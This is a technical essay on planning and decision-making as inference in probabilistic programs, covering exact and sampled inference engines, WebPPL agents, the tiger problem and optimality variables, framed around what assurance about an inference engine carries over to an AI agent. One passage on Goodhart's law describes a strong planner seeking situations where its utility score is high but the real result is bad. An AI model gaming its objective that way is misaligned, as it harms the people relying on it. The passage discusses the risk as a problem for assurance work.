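# Planning and decision-making as inference in probabilistic programs

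## Probabilistic programs, decisions and the meaning of assurance

A probabilistic program is a computer program that defines a probability distribution by making random choices and taking in observations. People write such programs to describe situations they know only in part, such as the position of a vehicle behind a noisy sensor or the word hidden in a distorted image. Separate software, called an inference engine, works out what the observations imply about everything the program leaves uncertain. If the program also contains actions and a score for their results, the engine can help choose an action through planning as inference, which computes a probability distribution in which better actions are more probable.

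AI safety researchers are interested in inference engines because they are unusually easy to check for AI systems. The program fixes the correct answer in advance, so researchers can prove that an algorithm reaches it or use tests to catch one that does not. An agent that acts on the engine's answers has more places where it can fail. Assurance here means a justified argument, by proof or by test, that a system meets a stated requirement under stated conditions. The cases that follow all concern how much assurance about the engine carries over to the agent.

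### One choice and one observation

*An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) describes probabilistic programs as ordinary programs that can also draw values at random and condition on observations. A standard puzzle in MIT's lecture slides *Discrete partially observable domains* (2025) needs only one random draw and one observation. A tiger is behind one of two doors, with equal probability. A listener hears it roar, and the roar seems to come from the correct side 85% of the time.

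```
tiger_left = flip(0.5)
roar_left  = flip(0.85) if tiger_left else flip(0.15)
observe roar_left
return tiger_left
```

Here flip(p) gives "true" with probability p, and the observe line discards every run in which the roar did not come from the left. Bayes' rule gives the posterior, which is the distribution over the remaining runs. The probability that the tiger is on the left and the roar comes from the left is 0.5 × 0.85. Dividing this by the total probability of a roar from the left, 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15, gives a posterior probability of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left.

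The division is difficult in larger programs because the denominator adds up every way the observation could have come about. Van de Meent and colleagues call this integral the crux of Bayesian inference because it rarely has a neat solution. One of their examples is a program that draws the distorted text images websites use to keep out bots. Conditioning the program on a particular image gives a distribution over the strings that might have produced it, but computing that distribution by summing over all strings takes exponential time.

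Even a short program can produce a result its author doesn't expect. Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024), in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*, discuss the puzzle of how many throws to expect when someone throws a die until it shows a 6 and every throw happens to be even. The answer is 1.5, although 3 is tempting because it is the answer for a die with only the faces 2, 4 and 6. The probability that a game ends on throw n with every throw even is (1/3)^(n−1) × 1/6, so long games usually include an odd number and are excluded. In a survey on a mathematician's blog, 27% of participants chose the correct answer. Writing the puzzle as a program with a loop and an observe statement leaves only one way to interpret it.

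An open-universe model represents uncertainty about which objects exist and which observations refer to the same object. In his slides *Safe AI*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gives an example, a program of a few lines for detecting people who run many fake accounts. The program draws the number of people (typically around a thousand) and makes most of them honest. Honest people get one login each, and dishonest people typically get around a hundred. Logins with the same dishonest owner trade with and recommend each other far more often than other logins do. Given only the record of transactions and recommendations, an inference engine can infer how many people there are and which logins share an owner.

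### Exact answers and sampled ones

Exact inference computes the posterior itself. Dice, a language for programs whose random choices have finitely many outcomes, shows how. Holtzen, Van den Broeck and Millstein (2020), in *Scaling Exact Inference for Discrete Probabilistic Programs*, explain it with a chain of three coins, in which each result sets the bias of the next. Listing all the paths to a final "true" gives a sum of four products, and each further coin doubles the number of paths. But once the second coin has landed, the first no longer matters to the third, so the sum factorises:

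0.1 × (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5) + 0.9 × (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.471

Dice finds such savings automatically. It translates the program into a logical formula, stores the formula as a graph in which repeated parts appear only once, and adds up the probabilities in a single pass. It handles programs with hundreds of thousands of random variables when they have enough of this structure, but exact inference remains very hard in the worst case.

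Monte Carlo inference approximates the posterior distribution with samples. The simplest version runs the program many times and discards the runs that contradict the observations, which leaves very few runs when the observations are improbable. Importance sampling keeps the runs and weights each by how well it fits the observations. Markov chain Monte Carlo moves from one candidate explanation to another, and in the long run visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. Sequential Monte Carlo suits data that arrive over time. It keeps a set of weighted guesses, reweights them at each new observation, and typically copies those with high weights and drops those with low weights. In all of these methods, averages over the samples approach the true values as the number of samples grows without limit.

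### From beliefs to actions

A Markov decision process, or MDP, adds choice. It consists of states, actions, a probability T(s, a, s′) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and a reward for each action in each state. The agent can see which state it is in. In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, it gets only a noisy observation o, which has probability O(s′, a, o) when action a has led to state s′. Such an agent can work from a belief state b, its probability distribution over the possible states given what it has done and seen. After each action and observation it computes a new one:

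$$b'(s') = \frac{1}{\eta}\, O(s', a, o) \sum_{s} T(s, a, s')\, b(s)$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each new state, the factor O adjusts this prediction for what the agent observed, and η is the total probability of that observation. This is Bayes' rule again, applied once per step. The belief state contains all the information in the history that is relevant to the future, so a policy, the rule for choosing actions, needs no other input. Utility is the quantity the policy should make large on average, here the sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards discounted.

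In MIT's version of the tiger problem, the reward is −1 for listening, 10 for opening the safe door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. After one roar from the left, the inference engine computes a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is behind the left-hand door. Opening the right-hand door then has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, compared with −1 for listening again. Looking one step ahead, these payoffs make opening a door better than listening only when the belief exceeds 0.9. After a second roar from the same side, the engine computes a belief of 0.97, which is above that threshold.

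### Russell's well-founded AI

Russell argues in his slides that black-box AI is unlikely to support the assurance and transparency that society needs, and he proposes an approach to safe AI called "well-founded AI". It starts from a rigorous, decomposable semantic base, such as probabilistic programming languages. The properties of a whole agent should follow from well-defined components and how they fit together. The underlying software should be verified, and the agent should run in a secure digital environment, on hardware that runs only programs with a proof of safety.

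In a 2023 interview about his fellowship in Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 programme, the foundation's *Community Perspective*, Russell explained that "well-founded" means having a rigorous understanding of how a system works, what it knows, what it wants and what it will do. He also hoped for "absolute confidence" that such systems would keep acting in the best interests of humans, which is far more than anyone has shown for any agent. The fellowship page, Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Russell*, lists three strands of the project, which he shares with his Berkeley colleagues Sanjit Seshia and Alvin Cheung: expressive probabilistic languages, a theory of agents built from components, and formal verification. Of the five papers on that page, one concerns a sequential Monte Carlo method for inference in probabilistic programs. The others cover topics such as look-ahead in a chess-playing neural network.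 Judging by their titles, none presents the theory that derives an agent's properties from its parts.

In a January 2026 webinar, Russell again suggested that training a giant black box may be the wrong way to build AI, because it does not support the guarantees people require (summarised in Stellar Moments, *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech*, 2026). Advocates of probabilistic programming stress its modularity. A page from the Japanese institute NII (2026) on MIT's probabilistic programming platforms, for example, describes programs that people can design, debug and test piece by piece. This is an advantage, but testing the pieces does not establish what the assembled program guarantees.

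### What can be assured about the engine

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, define verified AI as systems that are provably correct with respect to mathematically specified requirements. An inference engine is required to return the distribution that the program defines. Stating this requirement mathematically takes a formal semantics, which assigns a distribution to every program in the language. Languages are often used in practice before they have one. Stan was already popular for statistics when *Probabilistic Programming with Densities in SlicStan* (2018) gave the core of the language its first formal semantics, to the authors' knowledge.

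A semantics for a language makes it possible to prove an implementation correct. Holtzen and colleagues prove that the formula Dice uses for inference represents the same distribution as the original program. *A Verified Compiler for Probability Density Functions* (2017) goes further for a small language, with a proof checked in the theorem prover Isabelle. Isabelle also generates the running code, which leaves much less room for a mismatch between the theorem and the software.

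Sampling offers weaker guarantees. Convergence in the limit doesn't bound the error after an hour of running, and an agent has to act at some point. *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) gives an example of what can go wrong. A lost pedestrian starts somewhere within 3 km of home and walks random distances back and forth until he arrives, when his step counter reads about 1.1 km. The task is to infer where he started. Importance sampling in one system and a Markov chain method in Pyro gave clearly different histograms, and the user couldn't tell from either output which to trust.

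Their tool, GuBPI, settled the question by replacing each random number with an interval. A finite set of interval runs then covers every possible run, and adding up the smallest and largest weights gives lower and upper bounds on the true posterior. Pyro's histogram fell outside these bounds, so it was wrong. GuBPI took 84 minutes and Pyro about an hour, while a statistical test of the sampler ran for 32 hours without producing a result. Zaiser and colleagues later traced the error to an undocumented assumption in Pyro, apparently that every run of a program draws the same number of random values.

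The work GuBPI needs to compute such bounds grows exponentially with the number of random variables, and Beutner and colleagues recommend it mainly for testing other engines. Zaiser and colleagues gain speed by handling only discrete programs. Their tool Diabolo found bounds on the whole distribution for 37 of 43 benchmark programs with loops, each within three seconds. Of the other six, five have no bound of the required form and one ran out of time. For the die puzzle, Diabolo places the expected number of throws between 1.499 and 1.501.

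Diabolo also shows how to get a trustworthy answer from an untrustworthy search. It gives the hard equations to a fast numerical solver that makes rounding errors, then checks the solution in exact arithmetic. The solver need not be reliable, provided the check is sound. The idea extends to certificates, which are data delivered with an answer that let a small program check it without repeating the search. In the Future of Life Institute's grant summary *Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents* (2023), Stefano Ermon of Stanford proposed engines with such certificates of accuracy, arguing that exact methods do not scale and scalable ones mostly lack guarantees.

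A theorem about a method does not cover the code that implements it. When Beutner and colleagues compared GuBPI with an earlier tool that also computed bounds, they found three benchmark queries on which the two tools' bounds contradicted each other, although both were supposed to contain the true value. A simulation with a million samples agreed with GuBPI, so sampling, which offers no such guarantee, revealed an error in the earlier tool.

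### Four parts of an agent

A perfect inference engine does not guarantee a safe agent. In Ermon's summary, an agent's safety depends on accurate models and sound reasoning. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Russell and Seshia, 2024) proposes a framework with three components: a model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks the AI system against both. For an agent that acts on inferences, it is useful to distinguish four parts: the model, the utility, the inference and the choice of action. The tiger problem shows that a fault in any one of them can ruin the agent's decisions even when the other three are sound. The payoffs below are averages for the first door the agent opens, excluding the penalty for listening.

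| Faulty part | The fault | When the agent opens a door | True average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | When one side leads by two roars | +6.7 |
| Model | Hearing is 60% accurate; the program has 85% | When one side leads by two roars | −24 |
| Utility | The program has −10 for meeting the tiger, where −100 is right | At once | −45 |
| Inference | The engine counts each roar twice | After one roar | −6.5 |
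| Choice of action | The agent treats the likeliest state as certain | At once | −45 |

Only the fourth row describes a failure of the engine. In the second row, the engine computes exactly the belief that the program defines, but the program models the world incorrectly.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that any guarantee holds relative to a model. They reason that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps deserves a confidence of (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that confidence falls to about 37% after a thousand steps. The modeller may also leave out relevant variables, which the Berkeley group BerkeleyLearnVerify calls the "unknown variables" problem. One partial remedy is to assume less. *noDice* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2026) extends Dice with free choices, values to which the program assigns no probability. In its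 example, a vehicle crossing a runway may move fast or slowly at each step for reasons nobody can model. After three sensor readings that suggest the vehicle has crossed, the engine computes a probability of at most about 3.6% that it is still on the runway, whatever its speed at each step.

Utility has no comparable remedy. Dalrymple and colleagues point to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once it becomes a target. A measure of harm that works well in ordinary situations may fail under a strong planner, which seeks out situations where the score is high but the result is bad. The better the agent plans, the more accurate its utility must be, so improving the planner can undo the assurance established for the utility.

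Gürtler and Kaminski show with a four-line example that the best choice in each part of a program need not be the best choice overall. A fair coin picks one of two branches, and the goal is to make the program return "true" as often as possible. The first branch returns "true" with probability 0.75. The second offers a choice between two options. Option A passes an observation with probability 0.5 and then returns "true" with probability 0.5; for option B, both probabilities are 0.05. Within the second branch, A is ten times as likely as B to return "true" once the observation has passed. In the whole program, however, the probability of "true" is 0.667 with A and 0.717 with B, because nearly every run through the second branch fails its observation under B, and conditioning discards those runs. Proofs about the parts therefore do not simply add up to a proof about the agent. The example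 also shows a risk of planning by conditioning, since B scores higher by removing bad runs from the count, but an agent acting in the world would still experience them.

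## A decision-making agent in a few lines of WebPPL

An agent's model, utility, inference and choice of action fit into fewer than twenty lines of WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language built on JavaScript. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2016) develop such agents step by step in *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online book whose examples run in the reader's browser.

### Choosing a restaurant

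The book begins with an example of planning as inference in its simplest form. Tom wants pizza, which the Italian restaurant serves and the French one does not. The program picks a restaurant at random and conditions on Tom eating pizza, and the engine infers that he must have gone to the Italian restaurant.

Conditioning works here because Tom either gets what he wants or doesn't. Most choices are between gambles. Suppose a meal can be bad, good or spectacular, with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 at the Italian restaurant and 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 at the French one. Conditioning on a spectacular meal would favour the Italian restaurant by four to one, even though a bad meal is also four times as likely there. Evans and colleagues therefore replace the condition with a weight that depends on average utility. In slightly condensed form, their program looks like this:

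```
var eat = function(restaurant) {
  var probs = restaurant === 'italian' ? [0.2, 0.6, 0.2] : [0.05, 0.9, 0.05];
  return categorical(probs, ['bad', 'good', 'spectacular']);
};
var utility = function(meal) {
  var table = { bad: -10, good: 6, spectacular: 8 };
  return table[meal];
};
var agent = function(alpha) {
  return Infer({ model() {
    var choice = uniformDraw(['italian', 'french']);
    var eu = expectation(Infer({ model() { return utility(eat(choice)); } }));
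    factor(alpha * eu);
    return choice;
  }});
};
```

The function `eat` is the model of the world, and `utility` gives the value of each meal to Tom. Inside `agent`, `uniformDraw` picks a restaurant at random, so each starts with a probability of one half. The next line runs a second, inner inference with that choice held fixed. It works out the distribution of utilities the choice could lead to, and `expectation` takes the average:

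Italian: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.6 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2

French: 0.05 × (−10) + 0.9 × 6 + 0.05 × 8 = 5.3

The `factor` line adds alpha times this average to the logarithm of the run's probability, which multiplies the run's weight by the exponential of alpha times the average. With alpha at 1, the Italian runs get a weight of e^3.2, about 24.5, and the French runs get e^5.3, about 200.3. The outer `Infer` then rescales the weights to add up to 1, so the agent picks the French restaurant with probability 200.3 / 224.8, or about 89%.

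The inner inference has to average utility over the meals before `factor` applies the weight, because weighting each run by the utility of the one meal it drew would define a different agent.

### Softmax choice

The rule this program implements is called softmax choice. The probability of an action a is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\alpha\, EU(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha\, EU(a')}}$$

where EU(a) is the action's expected utility. Alpha controls how reliably the agent picks the better option. At 0 the agent chooses at random, and at 2 it picks the French restaurant 98.5% of the time. At 5 it goes to the Italian about three times in 100,000. As alpha grows without limit, the agent approaches one that always maximises expected utility.

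Evans and colleagues use softmax because they want to infer people's preferences from their choices, and people make mistakes. The odds between two actions depend on the difference in their expected utilities, so large mistakes are rarer than small ones. For an agent that should just act well, they set alpha to 100 or 1,000.

A moderate alpha that seems adequate in a test with two actions may be far too low for an agent with thousands. If Tom could choose among a hundred Italian restaurants and one French one, all with the same odds as before, an agent with an alpha of 1 would pick the French restaurant, the best choice, less than 8% of the time. Each Italian restaurant is unlikely to be picked, but their probabilities add up.

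Alpha also has meaning only relative to the scale of the utilities, because doubling every utility and halving alpha would produce the same choices. The tutorial *Analyzing Bayesian cognitive models* fixes the utilities in advance, so it can infer alpha for the same restaurant agent from a list of about forty choices, three of them Italian. The best-fitting value is about 1.2.

### Simulating the future self

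When an agent acts repeatedly, the value of an action depends on what the agent will do afterwards. Evans and colleagues handle this with two functions that call each other. The function `act` chooses an action by softmax, as before, and calls `expectedUtility` to evaluate each option. `expectedUtility` adds the immediate utility to the average utility of everything that follows, and to find out what follows it calls `act` for the next state. In symbols,

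$$EU_s[a] = U(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[EU_{s'}[a']\big]$$

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent will choose there. The recursion stops when time runs out or the agent reaches a final state.

In the book's first example, an agent starts at 0 on a line of whole numbers and makes four moves. On each move, it can step left, step right or stay. It receives a utility of 1 for each move it begins at 3, so it gets nothing unless its first three moves are all to the right. With alpha at 100, the agent predicts that it will keep stepping right on later moves, so it almost certainly steps right on the first.

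With alpha at 1, the same program steps right on the first move only 40% of the time, barely more than chance. Noise in the choice rule affects the agent's plans as well as its actions, because the agent predicts its own future choices with the same noise. From position 2 it would take the last step only 58% of the time, which lowers the value of reaching position 2 and, in turn, the value of stepping right at the start. The agent reaches the goal about 11% of the time.

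Randomness in the world also changes the plan. In another example, a hiker can reach a peak by a short path along the top of a steep hill or by a longer, safer path. If she always moves where she intends, she takes the short path. If she has a 10% chance of slipping sideways at each step, her first move is towards the long one. Only the slip probability differs between the two cases, and the model has no explicit rule about keeping away from the edge.

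The agent's plan is a full policy because it covers every state that might occur, including states the agent tries to avoid. If Alice slips onto the short path, the program has already computed what she should do there.

### Carrying a belief state

An agent that can't see the state has to choose actions based on its belief state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) divides such an agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief after each observation, and a policy, which turns the belief into an action. Both are short in WebPPL. The code below is for a version of the tiger problem that ends when the agent opens a door or runs out of time. The function `hear` produces a roar that comes from the correct side 85% of the time.

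```
var updateBelief = function(belief, action, heard) {
  return Infer({ model() {
    var state = transition(sample(belief), action);
    condition(hear(state, action) === heard);
    return state;
  }});
};
var expectedUtility = dp.cache(function(belief, action, timeLeft) {
  return expectation(Infer({ model() {
    var state = sample(belief);
    var now = utility(state, action);
    if (action !== 'listen' || timeLeft === 1) {
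      return now;
    } else {
      var heard = hear(transition(state, action), action);
      var newBelief = updateBelief(belief, action, heard);
      var nextAction = sample(act(newBelief, timeLeft - 1));
      return now + expectedUtility(newBelief, nextAction, timeLeft - 1);
    }
  }}));
});
```

`updateBelief` is the state estimator. It draws a state from the old belief, applies the action and keeps only the runs that produce the roar the agent heard. `expectedUtility` draws a possible state and a roar the agent might hear there, computes what the agent would then believe, and calls `act` with that belief to get the agent's next action. `act` is the same as before, except that it takes a belief instead of a state.

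When alpha is very large, this program computes the optimal value of a belief b with t steps left:

$$V_t(b) = \max_a \Big[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\, V_{t-1}(b^{a,o})\Big]$$

Here R(s, a) is the reward, and b^{a,o} is the updated belief after action a and observation o. The formula is the finite-horizon, undiscounted form of an equation in MIT's course notes *From HMMs to POMDPs to Bandits*. It has no separate term for the value of information, so listening adds value only by making better decisions possible later.

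The tiger problem shows how this works. With the same payoffs as before, including a cost of 1 for listening, the value of opening the more promising door depends on how far the roars from one side outnumber those from the other:

| Lead in roars | Belief about the tiger's side | Expected payoff of opening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

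With two steps left and no information, hearing one roar doesn't help the agent, because opening a door will still be worse than listening again whatever it hears. An agent that listens once and then opens a door anyway can expect −7.5, a figure also given in MIT's slides on the problem. With three steps left, the agent can listen twice and open a door if the roars agree, which happens 74.5% of the time. This plan is worth about +2.7 on average, compared with −3 for an agent that ignores what it hears.

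How long the agent should listen depends on the details of the task. In Kaelbling and colleagues' version, the game continues after each door is opened, with the tiger moved to a random door and later rewards discounted. The best policy is to listen until one side leads by two roars. If listening is only 65% accurate, the agent needs a lead of five. If the game instead ends once the agent opens a door, and the agent has unlimited time and doesn't discount rewards, a lead of three is best at the original accuracy. Its average total reward is about 5.2 after subtracting the cost of listening, compared with about 4.0 for a lead of two.

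### What planning costs

Simple recursion repeats a lot of work. An agent with ten moves on the number line has 3^10, or 59,049, possible sequences of moves. But many of them pass through the same position with the same time left, and the agent has to choose a move in only 100 combinations of position and time left. The wrapper `dp.cache` stores each result when the program first computes it and reuses it afterwards, so the running time grows only polynomially with the number of states and time steps. The book's library of ready-made agents, *webppl-agents*, depends on a separate package for this caching.

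Caching is safe for `act` and `expectedUtility` because their results depend only on their inputs. But caching a function that simulates one random walk by the agent would make it return the same walk every time, so a test that ran it a thousand times would contain only one sample.

Partial observability makes planning much harder, because a complete plan must specify an action for every sequence of observations. According to MIT's slides, the number of possible plans is about |A|^(|O|^H), where |A| is the number of actions, |O| the number of observations and H the number of steps. In the version of the tiger problem where the tiger moves each time a door is opened, there are 27 plans for two steps, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Kaelbling and colleagues found that only five of the 27 two-step plans are ever needed. Their algorithm saves time by avoiding the many plans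 that are not the best for any belief.

The recursive program avoids listing whole plans, but without caching it still branches on every action and observation. Caching helps a lot in the tiger problem. Ten roars can form 1,024 different left-right sequences, but the agent's belief depends only on how many came from each side, so there are 11 possible beliefs. In larger problems, beliefs may rarely repeat, so caching saves little computation. Evans and colleagues point out that even simple POMDPs, such as repeated choices between slot machines with unknown odds, take time that grows exponentially or worse with the size of the problem.

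Programmers can reduce the computation by making the agent less far-sighted, but this can change its behaviour. One of the book's agents plans as if it will stop learning after a few steps. It does well on slot machines, where every pull gives information immediately. The book then puts it in a city where it knows of one decent restaurant nearby. Two others are further away, one excellent and one terrible, and it must walk up to them to find out which is which. The full planner goes to look. The short-sighted agent skips the trip because it assumes it won't be able to tell them apart when it gets there, not because of any error in its model of the city or its utilities.

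### What an auditor can read off

An auditor can read the restaurant agent's actions, probabilities, utilities and alpha directly in the code. The program is small enough for exact inference, so the auditor can also work out how far each number can change before the decision changes. If only one utility changes, the French restaurant keeps the higher expected utility as long as a bad meal, originally −10, stays below 4, or a spectacular meal, originally 8, stays below 22. The decision therefore doesn't depend on getting either utility exactly right.

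In programs with many steps, the auditor can start the agent in a state it would normally avoid and see what it does. Evans and colleagues also print the expected utility of each action along the agent's route, which shows where it nearly chose a different action. But the policy is not written in the code, so the auditor has to run the planner to find, for example, the leads of two and five roars in the tiger problem. Kaelbling and colleagues show that software can sometimes extract the whole policy as a small diagram, which for the tiger problem can be summarized in one sentence about when to stop listening. They also warn that there is no known limit on the diagram's size in terms of the problem's size.

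The code can't show whether its numbers are true, and simulation may not help. The book's basic agents plan with the same `transition` function that the simulator uses to move them, so an error in it affects both the plan and the test. Likewise, if the agent's real hearing were worse than `hear` assumes, a simulation using `hear` would still give an average payoff of +6.7 for each door the agent opens after a lead of two roars.

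## Treating reward as evidence: where planning and inference differ

The restaurant agent averages utility over the possible meals before it weights a choice. Much of the literature on planning as inference skips this step and treats reward as evidence. The program conditions on a good outcome, and the engine infers which actions probably preceded it. The two calculations look alike, but they can lead to opposite choices when outcomes depend on luck.

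### From influence diagrams to optimality variables

The idea dates from the 1980s, when researchers drew decision problems as influence diagrams, graphs with nodes for decisions, chance events and utility. General inference algorithms already existed for belief networks, which contain only chance events. *A Method for Using Belief Networks as Influence Diagrams* (Cooper, 1988) showed how to apply those algorithms to decisions. It turns a decision into a random variable and replaces utility with a yes-or-no variable whose probability of "yes" is the utility rescaled to between 0 and 1. The probability of "yes" given a decision is then that decision's rescaled expected utility, so if all decisions start out equally probable, conditioning on "yes" makes the best one the most probable. *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods* (Shachter and Peot, 1992) applied more efficient inference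 methods to the same task.

In 2003, Hagai Attias planned sequences of actions by inferring the single most probable course of events. In 2006, Marc Toussaint and Amos Storkey instead adjusted the parameters of a policy to make success as likely as possible. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, consider Toussaint and Storkey's method exact, but closer to learning than to inference.

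The best-known version of the idea is in Levine's tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018). It adds an optimality variable O_t to each step, an invented observation that means "this step went well". Its probability rises exponentially with the reward r:

$$P(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = e^{r(s_t, a_t)}$$

Rewards must be zero or negative for this to be a probability. In a task with a fixed number of steps, subtracting a constant from every reward achieves this without changing the result. Conditioning on every step having gone well gives each trajectory τ, a complete sequence of states and actions, the posterior probability

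$$P(\tau \mid O_1 = \dots = O_n = 1) \propto P(\tau)\, e^{r_1 + \dots + r_n}$$

where P(τ) is the trajectory's probability when the agent acts at random. Adding up the probabilities of all trajectories that begin with a given action gives the probability of that action. The exponential is convenient because it turns a sum of rewards into a product, so each step can have its own observation and standard inference algorithms apply.

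### Why conditioning on success favours gambles

Suppose an agent can take a sure reward of 3 or a gamble with an even chance of 5 or 0. The gamble is worth 2.5 on average, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes the 3. With an optimality variable, each action gets a weight equal to the average of the exponentiated reward:

Sure reward: e^3 ≈ 20.1

Gamble: 0.5 × e^5 + 0.5 × e^0 ≈ 74.7

The posterior probability of the gamble is 74.7 / 94.8, or about 79%. Softmax choice, which exponentiates the expected reward, gives the sure option a weight of e^3 and the gamble a weight of e^2.5, so it picks the sure option about 62% of the time.

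The engine's result is correct. Success is much more likely after a win than after a loss, so conditioning on success changes both the agent's choice and its beliefs about the gamble. The gamble is won in 99.3% of the successful runs that include it, although the true chance of winning is 50%. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, describe this problem as "optimistic inference".

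The size of a possible loss hardly affects the posterior. If the gamble paid 5 or −1,000 with equal chances, its expected reward would be −497.5, but its posterior probability would still be 79%. The losing branch contributed only 0.5 of the total weight of 74.7 in the original gamble, so a larger loss can reduce that weight by at most 0.5.

The same mistake is easy to make in WebPPL. If Tom's program weighted each run by the utility of the one meal it drew, with alpha at 1, he would go to the Italian restaurant 62% of the time instead of 11%. The mistake has no effect when each action has only one possible outcome, because averaging before or after the exponential then gives the same result.

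Programs can also go wrong by conditioning on an event that has yet to happen. *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (Tolpin and Dobkin, 2021) gives an example in which Alice gets a reward of 1 if she avoids Bob, who goes to the first of two bars 55% of the time. She should always go to the second bar, for an expected reward of 0.55. An algorithm from earlier work on pursuit instead conditions her choice on a single sample of where Bob goes, as though she knew it in advance. She then goes to the second bar only 55% of the time. The algorithm predicts a reward of 1, but her true expected reward is about 0.51.

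### Five kinds of inference

"Inference" can mean several different calculations on the same program. Marginal inference adds up the probabilities of all trajectories. MAP (maximum a posteriori) inference finds the single most probable trajectory. Marginal MAP finds the best fixed sequence of actions, averaging over what might happen. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show that planning is a fourth kind of inference, because a policy can choose later actions in response to earlier events.

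They compare these calculations by writing each as an optimisation problem. The engine looks for a distribution q over states x and actions a that achieves

$$F_\lambda = \max_q \frac{1}{\lambda}\big(-E_\lambda(q) + H(q)\big)$$

The energy term E is low when q favours trajectories that are both likely and well rewarded, and it is the same for every kind of inference. The entropy term H measures how spread out parts of q are. It alone differs between the five:

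| Type of inference | What it evaluates | Entropy added at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | All trajectories together | $H(x_{t+1}, a_t \mid x_t)$ |
| Marginal, with uniform action probabilities | An agent acting at random | $H(x_{t+1}, a_t \mid x_t) - \log N_a$ |
| Planning | The best policy | $H(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t)$ |
| Marginal MAP | The best fixed sequence of actions | $H(x_{t+1}, a_t \mid x_t) - H(a_t)$ |
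| MAP | The best single trajectory | 0 |

N_a is the number of actions, and every type of inference except MAP also includes the entropy of the first state. Marginal inference counts randomness in the agent's actions toward the value, while planning inference counts only randomness in the world. The value from planning inference is at least as high as that from marginal MAP, which is at least as high as that from MAP. The three are equal when the starting state is known and every action has only one possible outcome. In general, marginal MAP comes closest to planning, but it is hard to compute even for an ordinary MDP.

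### Risk and the linear-programming limit

Using the planning entropy term does not stop the agent from gambling. That depends on λ, which sets the agent's attitude to risk. For a policy π and total reward R, the value from planning inference is

$$F_\lambda^{\text{planning}} = \frac{1}{\lambda} \max_\pi \log \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{\lambda R}\big]$$

With λ at 1, the gamble between 5 and 0 is worth as much as a sure 4.31, so planning inference still ranks it above the 3. The ranking reverses only when λ falls below about 0.16. As λ approaches zero, the value approaches the maximum expected reward.

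In this optimisation, λ controls optimism. The engine can use more favourable probabilities than the model's, but the objective subtracts a penalty for the difference, divided by λ. In the gamble with λ at 1, an assumed 99.3% chance of winning raises the expected reward to 4.97, and subtracting the penalty of 0.65 leaves 4.31. As λ approaches zero, the penalty for any departure from the model's probabilities grows without limit, so the engine has to use them.

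In this limit, the problem becomes a linear program, a type of optimisation for which fast and reliable solvers exist. Its unknowns are the probabilities q_t(x, a) that the agent is in state x and takes action a at time t:

$$\max_q \sum_{t,x,a} q_t(x,a)\,R_t(x,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{a} q_{t+1}(x',a) = \sum_{x,a} P(x' \mid x,a)\, q_t(x,a)$$

R_t(x, a) is the average reward for taking action a in state x. The constraint requires q's probability of arriving in each state to match the model's transitions, and q must also start from the correct initial distribution. The solution is an optimal policy for the original MDP.

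Shrinking λ doesn't help if the agent samples its actions from the marginal posterior. Small rewards make all actions almost equally probable, so in the example the sure option's probability doesn't exceed 50.5% at any scale. The agent has to pick the best action instead of sampling one.

### Planning for later reactions

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues built a small problem to show why the entropy term matters. An agent moves among six locations and earns a reward of 1 if it finishes at the goal. It starts at the goal, but its first action sends it to a random location, and the move that leads back depends on where it lands. The agent can also turn down a knob until every move leads to the goal, but this cuts the reward to 0.33.

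A planner that allows for its own later reactions leaves the knob alone, waits, and picks the right move at the end for a reward of 1. A planner based on marginal MAP uses its first five actions to turn the knob down and gets 0.33. It does this even though it replans at every step, because each plan is a fixed sequence that can't include a move that depends on where the agent is. An agent using exact MAP inference averages about 0.13.

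In large problems, a state can consist of many variables, and listing every combination of their values is impossible. Value belief propagation is an approximate method for these problems in which neighbouring parts of the model repeatedly exchange estimates. In an ordinary MDP it reduces to value iteration, the standard exact algorithm, but in larger problems it may fail to converge. A version of the linear program also works for these larger problems, and its answer is an upper bound on the best achievable reward.

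The team tested value belief propagation on 5,000 random problems small enough to solve exactly. When outcomes were highly random, it chose better actions than exact MAP or exact marginal MAP, because it approximates the planning problem while they solve different problems exactly. When outcomes were nearly certain, the two exact methods did better.

Tests on six domains from a 2011 planning competition, with ten problems per domain and 30 simulations per problem, gave a similar result. In the four domains where outcomes were almost certain, the new methods were competitive with the best existing ones. They clearly outperformed a strong planner based on marginal MAP in the other two, Game of Life and SysAdmin, which had randomness levels of 0.18 and 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

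### Inferring a whole policy

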